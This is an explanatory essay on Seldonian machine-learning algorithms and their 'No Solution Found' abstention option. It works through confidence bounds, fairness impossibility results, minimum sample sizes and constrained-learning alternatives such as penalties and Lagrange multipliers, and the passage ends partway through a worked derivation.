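# The "no solution found" option: why a safe learning algorithm must be allowed to abstain

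## How a learning algorithm can promise to meet a requirement

A machine-learning algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) when it declines to return anything it has learned. NSF is used mainly by Seldonian algorithms, whose designers can prove in advance that they will seldom return a result that breaks a requirement the user chose. For example, a clinic may require that a new rule for insulin doses not make low blood sugar more common. There may be no such rule, or there may be too few patient records to show that a rule meets the requirement. Researchers disagree about what the algorithm should do in these cases. Some want it to abstain by returning NSF. Others want it to return a result under a weaker requirement, or to abstain only where records are scarce.

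The idea grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the outcomes of earlier actions. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user set a minimum performance and the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a policy that falls below it. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended this to requirements other than performance, such as fairness between groups. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

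### From the best solution to an acceptable algorithm

A learning algorithm takes in data and returns a solution, written θ, which may be a classifier, a regression line, a policy or the weights of a neural network. In ordinary machine learning the designer chooses a set Θ of possible solutions and a primary objective f, such as accuracy, and the algorithm looks for

arg max over θ in Θ of f(θ).

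The algorithm cannot observe f(θ) directly, so it has to estimate it from the data. A larger problem is that a requirement missing from f can go unmet without anyone intending it. Thomas and colleagues simulated job applicants from two equally large groups, with aptitudes mostly between −3 and 3 and a résumé score equal to aptitude plus random noise. They then fitted ordinary least-squares lines to 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each. On average, the predictions were too low for the stronger group and too high for the weaker one, and the two mean errors differed by 0.67 points. More data would not have removed this gap, because even the line that minimises squared error over the whole population pulls every prediction towards the middle.

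One remedy is to subtract a penalty for unfairness from f, but the user must then pick the penalty's weight. In the simulation, a weight of about 4.9 brought the average gap down to 0.1, but the researchers could find that number only because they had a thousand simulated training sets to try it on. A user with one data set can't find the weight this way. A small data set may also look fair by chance, and then even a heavy penalty does nothing.

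Thomas and colleagues therefore changed what the designer searches for. Their Seldonian optimisation problem is

arg max over a in A of f(a), subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here a is a learning algorithm, A is the set of algorithms the designer considers, D is the training data and a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns. The objective f now rates algorithms. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and values above 0 are unacceptable. The largest tolerated probability of returning an unacceptable solution is δ. The condition after "subject to" is the behavioural constraint. A user may impose several, each with its own g and δ. Designers rarely find the best algorithm in A, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies its behavioural constraints, regardless of its score on f.

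The probability in the constraint comes from the randomness of the training data D. If the clinic had seen other patients, D would have been different and the algorithm might have returned another solution. With δ = 0.05, the constraint means that if one drew many training sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unacceptable solution. A particular θ has a fixed value of g(θ), so it is either acceptable or not, and it makes no sense to speak of a 95% chance that it is acceptable. In its tutorials on the framework, UMass Amherst, Thomas's university, stresses that only an algorithm, not a single solution, can satisfy the constraint.

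The algorithm promises 1 − δ confidence rather than certainty because any finite sample can be misleading. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) wrote in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the same work, that it is in general impossible to guarantee that a learning algorithm will never produce undesirable behaviour.

### The standard algorithm

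Many Seldonian algorithms share one design. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* gives a basic version, with the warning that it is one of many possible examples.

The algorithm splits the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂. It uses D₁ to pick a single candidate solution, θc. It then runs a safety test, which averages the candidate's undesirable behaviour over the cases in D₂ and adds an allowance for chance. The result is an upper confidence bound, which has at least a 1 − δ probability of being no lower than the true g(θc). If the bound is at most 0, the algorithm returns θc. Otherwise it returns NSF, and the user typically stays with the baseline, the solution already in use.

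The proof that this meets the constraint is short. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives it for a version that trains language models. The algorithm returns an unacceptable solution only if g(θc) is above 0 and its upper bound is at or below 0. The bound is then below g(θc), which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. The proof does not depend on the quality of the candidate, so a careless choice of θc can leave the user without a solution but does not weaken the guarantee. The proof does rely on the convention that NSF is acceptable, g(NSF) ≤ 0, which needs a separate justification.

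δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution, as a share of all training sets, including those on which it abstains. It does not limit the share of *returned* solutions that are unacceptable. If no acceptable solution exists, every solution the algorithm returns is unacceptable, and the guarantee is only that it returns one on at most 5% of training sets.

The data are split because an algorithm that tries many candidates and keeps the best-looking one tends to keep one whose estimate was lucky on those particular data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe the same problem with policies, where picking the most aggressive one that still looks safe favours estimates that understate the true risk. According to Thomas and colleagues, if the algorithm computes a bound for every solution in Θ and picks from those that pass, the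 probability of an unacceptable choice can be as large as δ times the number of solutions, up to 1. For example, if twenty unacceptable candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 64% of the time. With the split, the algorithm chooses θc without using D₂, so the safety test checks one fixed candidate and the chance of passing an unacceptable one stays at 5%.

When the candidates form a short list fixed in advance, an algorithm can instead test each one. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an algorithm that computes a bound for each policy on a list and returns the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, or NO SOLUTION if none does. In general, a designer can preserve the overall guarantee in such a search by dividing δ by the length of the list. This makes each test harder to pass as the list grows,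 and it does not work for the infinite set of weights a neural network might have.

The best way to split the data between candidate selection and the safety test is unsettled. Thomas and colleagues used 20% for candidate selection and 80% for the safety test in their regression experiments. *Safety Test*, the UMass Amherst tutorial page with the code, uses 40% and 60%, calls the choice arbitrary and leaves the best split as an open question.

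A candidate chosen only to maximise f on D₁ will often fail the safety test, so the algorithm usually restricts its search to solutions that look likely to pass. For each θ, it computes the bound that the safety test would produce if D₂ resembled D₁, using the size of D₂ in the formula. These predictions are still too optimistic when f and g conflict, because the search overfits D₁. UMass Amherst's fix, which its tutorial calls a hack, is to double the allowance for chance during candidate selection. Chittepu and colleagues also inflate the allowance when they train their models, using multipliers they chose by experiment.

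### Two ways to compute the bound

Everything rests on the upper confidence bound. The more cautious choice comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem of 1963 about averages of bounded quantities. For n independent measurements that all lie in a range of width b, the bound is

sample mean + b·√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

The user needs to know only the range of the distribution. The guarantee holds at every sample size and for every distribution within that range, a property that *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) defines as guaranteed coverage. The allowance is wide because the formula has to cover the worst distribution that fits in the range.

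The alternative is the bound from Student's t-test:

sample mean + (s/√n)·t,

where s is the standard deviation of the sample and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This allowance shrinks when the measurements vary little, so it is usually much tighter. But it is exact only for normally distributed measurements. For other data it leans on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements comes close to a normal distribution, and "close" is all the user gets. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such a bound quasi-Seldonian.

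### A worked example

Suppose a model answers customers' questions and a reviewer can mark each answer as harmful or harmless. The user requires a harm rate of at most 10%, with δ = 0.05. Then g(θ) is the true harm rate minus 0.10, and each test case counts as 1 if harmful and 0 if harmless, so b = 1. Hoeffding's allowance is √(ln 20/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, with 1,000 cases in the safety test, and 12.2 points with 100 cases.

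| Test cases | Harmful answers | Hoeffding bound | Outcome | t bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 9.9% | returns candidate | 7.2% | returns candidate |
| 1,000 | 70 | 10.9% | NSF | 8.3% | returns candidate |
| 100 | 0 | 12.2% | NSF | 0% | returns candidate |

In the second row, the candidate harmed 7% of the test customers, well under the limit, but the Hoeffding version still abstains. NSF therefore means only that the bound was too high to show that the candidate is acceptable.

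The third row is more extreme. With 100 cases, the Hoeffding version abstains even if none of them involves harm, and it would need 150 harmless cases to bring the bound down to 10%. Much of this is because the inequality is loose. If the true harm rate were above 10%, the probability of getting 100 harmless answers in a row would be below 3 in 100,000, so the data are much stronger evidence of safety than the bound suggests.

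The t bound fails in the other direction, because it can be too low. If the sample contains no harms, the standard deviation is zero, so the allowance and the bound are both zero, whether there were 100 cases or two. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) repeats the common advice to use at least 30 measurements, but 30 is not enough for a fairly rare harm. With 30 cases, the t version returns any candidate that produces at most one harm. A candidate with an unacceptable true harm rate of 11% does so about 14% of the time, nearly three times the 5% the user agreed to. The approximation is much better with 1,000 cases, where a candidate just over the 10% limit is returned about 6% of the time.

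Thomas and colleagues accept this trade. They argue that Hoeffding's inequality can require an impractical amount of data and that scientists rely on t-tests even in high-risk medical research. The tutorial for the Seldonian Toolkit, a public software library, also uses the t-test, and its developers note that the resulting algorithms are technically quasi-Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues add that a designer should not call a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by assuming that data are normally distributed when real data will be only roughly normal. The language-model algorithm of Chittepu and colleagues is quasi-Seldonian by that standard because their theorem assumes normality, although they also show how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead when the measurements are bounded.

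Their experiment offers modest reassurance about the approximation. With δ = 0.1, none of 30 training runs returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, a method with a true failure rate of 10% would produce this result about 4% of the time. However, the runs resampled a common pool of data, so they were not fully independent.

Neither bound helps if the test cases differ from those the solution will face in use. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the distribution of users' prompts stays the same after training, and they warn that harmful prompts may become more common or that people may rephrase them to evade detection. Their g also depends on a second model, trained on human judgements, that scores how harmful each answer is. The 1 − δ applies to those scores, so if the scoring model wrongly rates an answer as harmless, the safety test counts it as harmless too. Adding test cases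 does not correct such errors.

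## The case for letting the algorithm abstain

Thomas and colleagues give two reasons for letting a learning algorithm return NSF. The request may be impossible to satisfy, or there may be too little data. In either case, an algorithm that always returns a solution can break its behavioural constraint more often than δ allows, so a designer who removes the option to abstain must also weaken the guarantee.

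### Requests that no solution can meet

In the simulation of job applicants, the stronger group's aptitudes average 1 and the weaker group's average −1. Suppose an employer wants the average prediction and the average prediction error each to differ between the groups by at most ε. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Predicting the same aptitude for everyone removes the gap in average predictions, while using each applicant's résumé score as the prediction removes the gap in average errors, because the noise in the scores averages zero in both groups.

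The trouble comes when the employer wants both. An error is the prediction minus the true outcome, so for any rule

gap in mean outcomes = gap in mean predictions − gap in mean errors.

If both gaps on the right lie between −ε and ε, the gap on the left is at most 2ε in size.

The applicants' outcome gap is 2, so the employer can keep both the prediction gap and the error gap within ε only if ε is at least 1. That is very loose compared with the limit of 0.1 that Thomas and colleagues set on the error gap alone. The least-squares line predicts two-thirds of the résumé score, which gives a prediction gap of 1.33 and an error gap of −0.67. A flatter line narrows the prediction gap and widens the error gap by the same amount. The proof does not depend on how the rule makes its predictions or how many applicants it learned from, so neither a neural network nor a larger data set would help.

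Thomas and colleagues conclude that a Seldonian algorithm given both demands should return NSF with high probability, which they liken to replying "I cannot do that." The required probability depends on how the employer writes the constraints. If each demand has its own δ of 0.05, the algorithm may return a solution on at most 10% of training sets, because every solution violates at least one demand. If the employer combines the demands into a single constraint, with g above 0 whenever either fails, the limit is 5%.

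The employer could not have settled the question by doing the algebra first, because the answer would still depend on the outcome gap, which the employer has to learn from data. People also make contradictory requests without noticing, as a dispute about criminal justice showed.

COMPAS is a tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing in both groups, since about the same share of those with the rating went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool could satisfy both sides. For any group,

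FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk.

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. For example, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%, the false positive rate is 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

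Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the share of positive cases matches the score in each group.
- People who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in each group.
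- People who turn out to be negative cases have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of positive cases. A second theorem shows that they can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions holds approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the tool is given the true probability for every combination of features, so the conflict would remain even with unlimited data.

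Some requests for fairness can be met despite these theorems, because users may tolerate some difference between groups. In Chouldechova's data, a classifier that rates everyone as high risk has the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, and its PPV is 51% in one group and 39% in the other. A user who accepts a 12-point gap in PPV can therefore have all three properties, although this classifier is useless. Whether a request is impossible depends on the tolerance and on facts about the population that the user may not know.

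The Seldonian framework makes such requests more likely because it gives users more freedom. In one of Thomas and colleagues' classification algorithms, the user types a formula for g, built from quantities such as the false positive rate in each group. A user can therefore enter two formulas that conflict. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues argue that earlier fairness methods could not report such a conflict because each method enforced one definition chosen by its designers.

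### Too few data to choose safely

Even when an acceptable solution exists, the data may not be enough to identify it. Thomas and colleagues assert this without a general proof. The proof below adapts the two-point method, a standard technique from statistics.

Suppose there are two solutions, θ₁ and θ₂, and two data distributions, P and Q. Under P only θ₁ is acceptable, and under Q only θ₂ is. The algorithm receives data from one of the two distributions with no indication of which, so its guarantee must hold under both. Let TV be the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole data set under P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. TV is 0 if these distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

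An algorithm that always answers makes an error under P when it returns θ₂ and under Q when it returns θ₁. Since it returns θ₁ whenever it does not return θ₂, the two error probabilities add up to

1 − [Pr_Q(returns θ₂) − Pr_P(returns θ₂)] ≥ 1 − TV.

If the total variation distance is below 1 − 2δ, at least one of the errors has a probability above δ, so no algorithm that always answers can be Seldonian.

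An algorithm that may abstain can keep both errors at or below δ, but it has to abstain often. Under P, it returns θ₂ with probability at most δ. It also returns θ₁ with probability at most δ under Q, and the probability of that event under P can be higher by at most TV. Under P, it therefore returns a solution with probability at most 2δ + TV, so that

Pr_P(NSF) ≥ 1 − 2δ − TV.

The same argument gives the same bound under Q.

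For example, suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time under P and 45% of the time under Q. Let θ₁ be a bet on heads and θ₂ a bet on tails, and call a bet acceptable if it wins more often than it loses. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most 0.32 for 10 tosses and 0.63 for 40. With δ = 0.05, any Seldonian algorithm must therefore abstain at least 58% of the time after 10 tosses and at least 27% of the time after 40. An algorithm that always bets after 10 tosses will be wrong at least 34% of the time under at least one of P and Q.

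Pinsker's inequality is loose, so the algorithm must abstain more often than the inequality implies. An exact calculation shows that even the best possible algorithm abstains 80% of the time after 10 tosses and 60% after 40. Abstention becomes unnecessary at about 270 tosses, when an algorithm that always picks the more frequent side is wrong no more than 5% of the time.

The proof assumes that no solution is acceptable under both distributions. If there is one, the algorithm can always return it. For example, if the requirement is that a new insulin rule not make low blood sugar more common, the current rule always passes, and returning NSF leaves that rule in place. The proof matters more for fixed limits, such as a maximum harm rate, because the current solution may exceed them.

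Thomas and colleagues also tested their Seldonian algorithm in 200 trials on simulated diabetes patients, comparing it with an algorithm that picked the dosing rule with the best estimated performance. The comparison algorithm often returned a rule that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar, while the Seldonian algorithm never returned such a rule. However, the comparison algorithm had neither a behavioural constraint nor an option to abstain, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from abstaining.

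Their classification experiment is a more even comparison. They predicted whether Brazilian students would have a grade average above 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and 250 trials. Two of the comparison algorithms, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, were built for fair classification but always returned a classifier. Each was unfair under at least one definition, and only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. The methods also differ in how they search for a classifier, but the result is consistent with the idea that an algorithm designed for fairness still needs a test that its classifier can fail.

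A user with too little data could drop the constraint and fit an ordinary regression. Thomas and colleagues reject this because a shortage of data does not oblige anyone to use a method without guarantees. They also describe a weaker requirement, under which the algorithm only has to avoid negligence. It may return a solution unless a third party could use the same data to show, with high confidence, that the solution is unacceptable.

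This reverses the burden of proof. In the customer-question example with 100 test cases, the algorithm adds Hoeffding's allowance of 12.2 points to the observed harm rate. Under the negligence rule, a critic would subtract it, so a model that gave harmful answers to 22 of 100 customers would still pass. With fewer cases, the rule is even more lenient. Thomas and colleagues note that an algorithm using this rule can return a solution with any amount of data, but they do not find its guarantee satisfying.

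### The smallest sample that can certify a rate

When g concerns how often something bad happens, there is a simple formula for the least amount of data that can show a solution to be acceptable. Suppose the highest acceptable harm rate is α. A solution with a harm rate at that limit produces n harmless test cases in a row with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and a solution just above the limit does so almost as often. No sample looks better than one without any harm, so a test that ever approves a solution should approve it then. To keep the error at or below δ, the test needs

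(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 0.05, a limit of 10% requires at least 29 harmless cases and a limit of 5% requires at least 59. Thomas and colleagues mention a tumour classifier that is allowed to miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. Certifying that limit would require testing the classifier on 2,995 malignant tumours, even if it caught every one.

The formula shows how much of the abstention in the earlier example was avoidable. Hoeffding's inequality required 150 harmless cases for a 10% limit, while an exact test requires only 29. With fewer than 29, an algorithm that approves a solution because every case was harmless violates its safety guarantee, as the t version does.

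The same minimum appears in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016). Neyman-Pearson classification is for problems where one kind of error, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, matters more than the other. The user sets a limit α on the probability of the more serious error, and the algorithm tries to make the probability of the other as small as possible.

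Their algorithm works with any classifier that gives each person a score, with higher scores meaning that the person is more likely to be healthy. It sets aside n cancer patients, computes their scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. It then uses the k-th score as a threshold and calls people healthy only if they score above it. The probability that the true error rate exceeds α is at most

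v(k) = Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j patients out of n. The algorithm picks the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, because a lower threshold wrongly alarms fewer healthy people. The strictest choice is k = n, where v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ. If even this is above δ, no threshold qualifies. The user must then find more patients or accept a larger α or δ.

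Tong and colleagues also tested the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the error in the sample within the limit. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 people each, with α = 5%, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate within the limit. Estimating the error by cross-validation did not help. More data would make the typical excess smaller, but about half of the classifiers would still exceed the limit, because the method sets the estimated error right at the limit and leaves no margin.

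Researchers still use the algorithm. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes it with default values of 0.1 for both α and δ, which require at least 22 cases.

The minimum of a few dozen cases must come from the group the requirement concerns, which is often the rarest. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lung-cancer data set with 181 patients, of whom only 31 have mesothelioma. To limit the error on mesothelioma patients to 5% with 95% confidence, the algorithm must set aside 59 of them. Even if it used all 31 to set the threshold and none to train the classifier, there could be about a 20% chance that the error rate exceeds 5%. Fairness requirements raise the same problem. The regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues pairs each member of the smaller group with a member of the larger one, so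 extra data on the larger group add no new pairs.

Stronger assumptions can remove the need for a minimum number of cases. Tong and colleagues assume that the features of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, which lets them calculate a threshold from estimated means and variances. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which is hard to check with only 31 patients because, on average, fewer than two of them would fall in the 5% tail beyond the correct threshold.

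The minimum applies only to solutions that need evidence. A classifier that labels everyone as having cancer never tells a cancer patient that they are healthy, and we need no data to show this. Neyman-Pearson classification therefore always has an acceptable solution, but the data may not support a useful one.

### Making NSF an acceptable output

Without NSF, the Seldonian optimisation problem may have no answer, because if every solution in Θ is unacceptable, every algorithm that returns one breaks the constraint. Thomas and colleagues fix this by adding NSF to Θ and defining g(NSF) ≤ 0 for every constraint. An algorithm that returns NSF on every data set then satisfies all the constraints with certainty, so at least one Seldonian algorithm always exists.

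The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues has the opposite sign, g(NSF) > 0. An abstention would then count as undesirable behaviour, so the algorithm could abstain on at most a share δ of data sets and would have to return an acceptable solution with probability at least 1 − δ. No algorithm can do that when the request is impossible, or in the coin example after 10 tosses. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the preprint later calls the algorithm that always returns NSF Seldonian, which is true only if g(NSF) ≤ 0. The 2019 version has the correct sign.

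The misprinted condition describes something users might want, a high probability of getting a solution that works. The corrected condition guarantees only that the algorithm will rarely return a bad one. Abstaining satisfies that condition by definition, but whether it is harmless in practice depends on what the user does next. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not be viable when someone must make a decision other than NSF.

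If algorithms may abstain, the safest one is an algorithm that never returns a solution. Thomas and colleagues call this algorithm "trivially Seldonian" and reply that a well-designed objective f should give it a low value, so that researchers look for algorithms that abstain less. Statisticians similarly judge a test by both its false rejections and its power. A test that never rejects the null hypothesis never rejects it wrongly, but researchers discard it because it cannot detect anything.

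This reply answers the charge that the definition is empty, but much then depends on f, and how f should score an abstention is a separate problem. The reply also implies that a user can't learn much about an algorithm's quality from δ alone. Two algorithms can both satisfy the definition with δ = 0.05 even if one returns a solution on 90% of data sets and the other on none. To compare them, a user also needs the solution rate, the probability, over data sets, that the algorithm returns a solution.

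### What the guarantee says about a returned solution

The solution rate also affects how much a user should trust a solution after receiving it. Since δ is a share of all training sets, the limit for returned solutions alone comes from dividing it by the solution rate:

share of returned solutions that are unacceptable ≤ δ / solution rate.

With δ = 0.1 and a solution rate of 80%, up to 12.5% of the returned solutions can be unacceptable. With δ = 0.05 and a solution rate of 10%, up to 50% can be. An algorithm that abstains often can therefore satisfy its guarantee even when half of the solutions it returns are unacceptable.

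The coin example shows that this can happen even with a well-designed algorithm. After 10 tosses, the algorithm that abstains least makes the right bet 15% of the time and the wrong bet 5% of the time. It meets δ = 0.05 exactly, but a quarter of its bets are wrong. After 40 tosses, one in eight of its bets is wrong.

The explanation by Thomas and colleagues makes this easy to miss. They write that, over many training sets, at most roughly 100δ% "of the resulting solutions" would produce undesirable behaviour. This is correct if abstentions count as solutions, as they formally do once NSF is in Θ, but not for the solutions that people would actually use.

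No useful algorithm can limit the share of bad solutions among those it returns for every data distribution. Unless something rules it out, any data set on which the algorithm returns a solution could also have come from a population in which every solution is unacceptable. In that population, all of the solutions it returns are bad, however rarely it returns one.

Limiting the share of returned solutions that are unacceptable requires an assumption about how often users make impossible requests. Suppose the safety test passes 5% of unacceptable candidates and 80% of acceptable ones. If half of all candidates are acceptable, about 6% of the returned solutions are unacceptable. If only one candidate in ten is acceptable, 36% are. A user who has reason to think the requirement is very hard to meet should therefore choose a δ well below the error rate they would accept among returned solutions,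 although a smaller δ also makes the algorithm abstain more often.

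## The case for always returning a solution

When an algorithm abstains, the user still has to make the decision. An employer with a thousand new applications still has to choose which to read first, and a doctor still has to set a dose for a waiting patient. Researchers who want algorithms to always return a solution also argue that one that narrowly misses a requirement is often more useful than none, and that the requirement may have been only a guess.

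Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, give image recognition as an example of such guessing. Designers know that a classifier should still recognise a rotated object, but not how much rotation it should tolerate, because that depends on the images and on what the model can represent. Often they can find out how much a limit worsens the model's performance only by training a model under it. The same problem arises when a designer limits a forecast's error at each future time step. If the limits are too strict, there may be no version of the model that meets them all, and the effect of relaxing any one of them is hard to predict, according to *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024).

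Strict guarantees can also require a lot of data. In the simulation of job applicants, Thomas and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on the gap in mean errors. Their algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality needed around 500,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not. The t-test version needed around 1,500, which is still more than many employers have.

### Penalties

The simplest way to guarantee an answer is to turn the requirement into a penalty, also called a soft constraint. The algorithm looks for

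arg max over θ in Θ of f(θ) − λ·v(θ),

where v(θ) is the size of the violation and λ is a weight that the user picks. Every θ has a score, so the algorithm always has something to return. With λ = 0 it ignores the requirement, and as λ grows it gives up more of f to reduce the violation.

The result depends heavily on the weight λ. In the simulation, a λ of about 4.9 kept the average gap within the limit of 0.1. Thomas and colleagues considered a user whose choice of λ is off by a factor of two. At 2.45, the average gap is well above 0.1, while at 9.8 the gap is small enough but the predictions are less accurate than they need to be.

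The right weight also depends on the form of the penalty. The formula in the preprint penalizes the absolute gap. With unlimited data, it gives a gap of 0.1 at a weight of only 0.85 and no gap at weights of 1 or more. A penalty on the squared gap would need a weight of about 4.3 to give the same gap of 0.1. The simulation may have used the square, since 4.3 is much closer to the reported 4.9 and to the 4.0 in a figure caption.

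Thomas and colleagues argue that users can choose a limit more easily than a weight because the limit is in a unit they understand. A limit of 0.1 caps the difference in average prediction error at 0.1. To choose a weight, users must decide how much mean squared error to accept for a given reduction in that difference, and they rarely know the mean squared error before they analyse the data. An algorithm could compute the whole trade-off curve, but the user would still have to pick a point on it.

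A cautious user might choose a large weight. In the simulation the loss of accuracy is tolerable, since removing the gap entirely raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 1. But a large weight does not help when a small training set looks fair by chance.

An algorithm can use a penalty and still abstain. One of Thomas and colleagues' algorithms uses a penalty to choose the candidate solution and then runs the usual safety test. A badly chosen penalty weight can reduce accuracy or make the algorithm return "no solution found", but it does not weaken the safety guarantee.

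### Meeting a requirement approximately

An algorithm can also find the weight from the data. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, describe one that alternates between two steps. It trains a model to minimise its loss plus λ times the violation, and then it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·ĝ(θ)).

Here ĝ(θ) is g measured on the training data, and η is a small step size. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the model violates the requirement and falls when the model satisfies it with a margin, so the user sets only the limit.

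Chamon and Ribeiro also define what such a learner should achieve, which they call PACC learning, after the title of their paper. Let τ be a tolerance. Given enough data, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a solution that satisfies two conditions:

- Its expected loss is at most τ above that of the best solution that meets the requirement.
- Its violation is at most τ, so g(θ) ≤ τ.

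The second condition is weaker than a behavioural constraint, which requires g(θ) ≤ 0. In the customer-question example, a tolerance of 0.02 raises a 10% harm limit to 12%. But the Seldonian definition has no equivalent of the first condition, so an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian but is not a PACC learner.

The tolerance lets the algorithm always return a solution. In the coin example, no algorithm could reliably pick the right side after 10 tosses, so a Seldonian algorithm had to abstain most of the time. But the wrong bet wins 45% of the time, five percentage points below even. With τ = 0.05, both bets are acceptable, so the algorithm can bet every time.

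A user who cannot accept a violation of τ can tighten the limit by τ in advance. A solution that exceeds the stricter limit by at most τ still meets the original one. This works only if some solution meets the original limit with a margin of at least τ, and for their practical method Chamon and Ribeiro assume that a solution with some margin exists. Their theory therefore does not cover impossible requests. If an employer demands both a small prediction gap and a small error gap, at least one violation stays large, so at least one weight keeps growing until the program stops, and the program still returns a model.

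The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that it holds if the number of cases is at least

C·(d + ln(1/δ))/τ²,

where C is a constant they do not specify and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the solutions in Θ can fit. With d = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.02, this is about 2.5 million times C. They stress that ordinary learning without requirements needs the same order of data. A safety test needs far less because it checks one candidate, so the size of Θ does not enter the formula.

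This theorem applies to a learner that finds the best solution among all those that meet the requirement on the training data, which nobody knows how to do reliably for a neural network. For the alternating algorithm, Chamon and Ribeiro prove only that the sum of the loss and the weighted violation ends up near the best achievable loss. A low loss can offset a violation in that sum, so the result does not limit the violation.

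Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024), acknowledge that such algorithms cannot guarantee a result that meets the requirement unless the user randomises over all the models produced during training. For example, training might swing between a model four points over the limit and another four points under it. Picking one at random for each decision meets the limit on average, but keeping only the last model may leave the user with the one over the limit. They also bound how far a single model can violate the requirement, under assumptions about the curvature of the function that gives the lowest penalised loss for each penalty weight.

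More recent work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that a variant with an additional penalty on violations comes close to meeting the requirement with high probability, again under several assumptions. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) points out that earlier guarantees include an error that no amount of data can remove. It shows that its own method avoids this error in favourable problems, but that in others an error remains, whose size depends on the problem. The amount of data needed depends on the unknown distribution, so a user cannot know in advance whether they have enough.

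These methods can still be useful without a certificate. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Reversing a person's recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8% of the test cases. When they trained the network with a constraint against such changes, that figure fell to less than 1%. An employer who must use a model would reasonably prefer the constrained one, even if no one has proved that it meets an exact limit.

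### Letting the algorithm loosen the requirement

Hounie and colleagues go further and let the algorithm change the limit. They replace g(θ) ≤ 0 with g(θ) ≤ u, where u ≥ 0 is the amount of loosening. Let P(u) be the lowest expected loss under the loosened limit. More loosening can only lower P(u), so the user also chooses a cost h(u), which starts at zero and rises with u. The algorithm then minimises

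P(u) + h(u).

It loosens the limit as long as the next small step reduces the loss by more than it adds to the cost, and stops where the two are equal. The Lagrange multiplier λ measures how much the loss would fall per unit of loosening, so the stopping rule is

h′(u) = λ(u).

With the quadratic cost h(u) = βu²/2, the rule becomes u = λ/β. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses this version to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with the constraint that each layer must reduce the loss by a set fraction.

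We can work out the rule exactly for the simulated job applicants. If the gap in mean errors may be at most ε, with ε no larger than two-thirds, the lowest possible mean squared error is

1 − ε + 0.75ε².

The multiplier is therefore 1 − 1.5ε. Starting from a limit of 0.1, the algorithm loosens it by u = 0.85/(β + 1.5).

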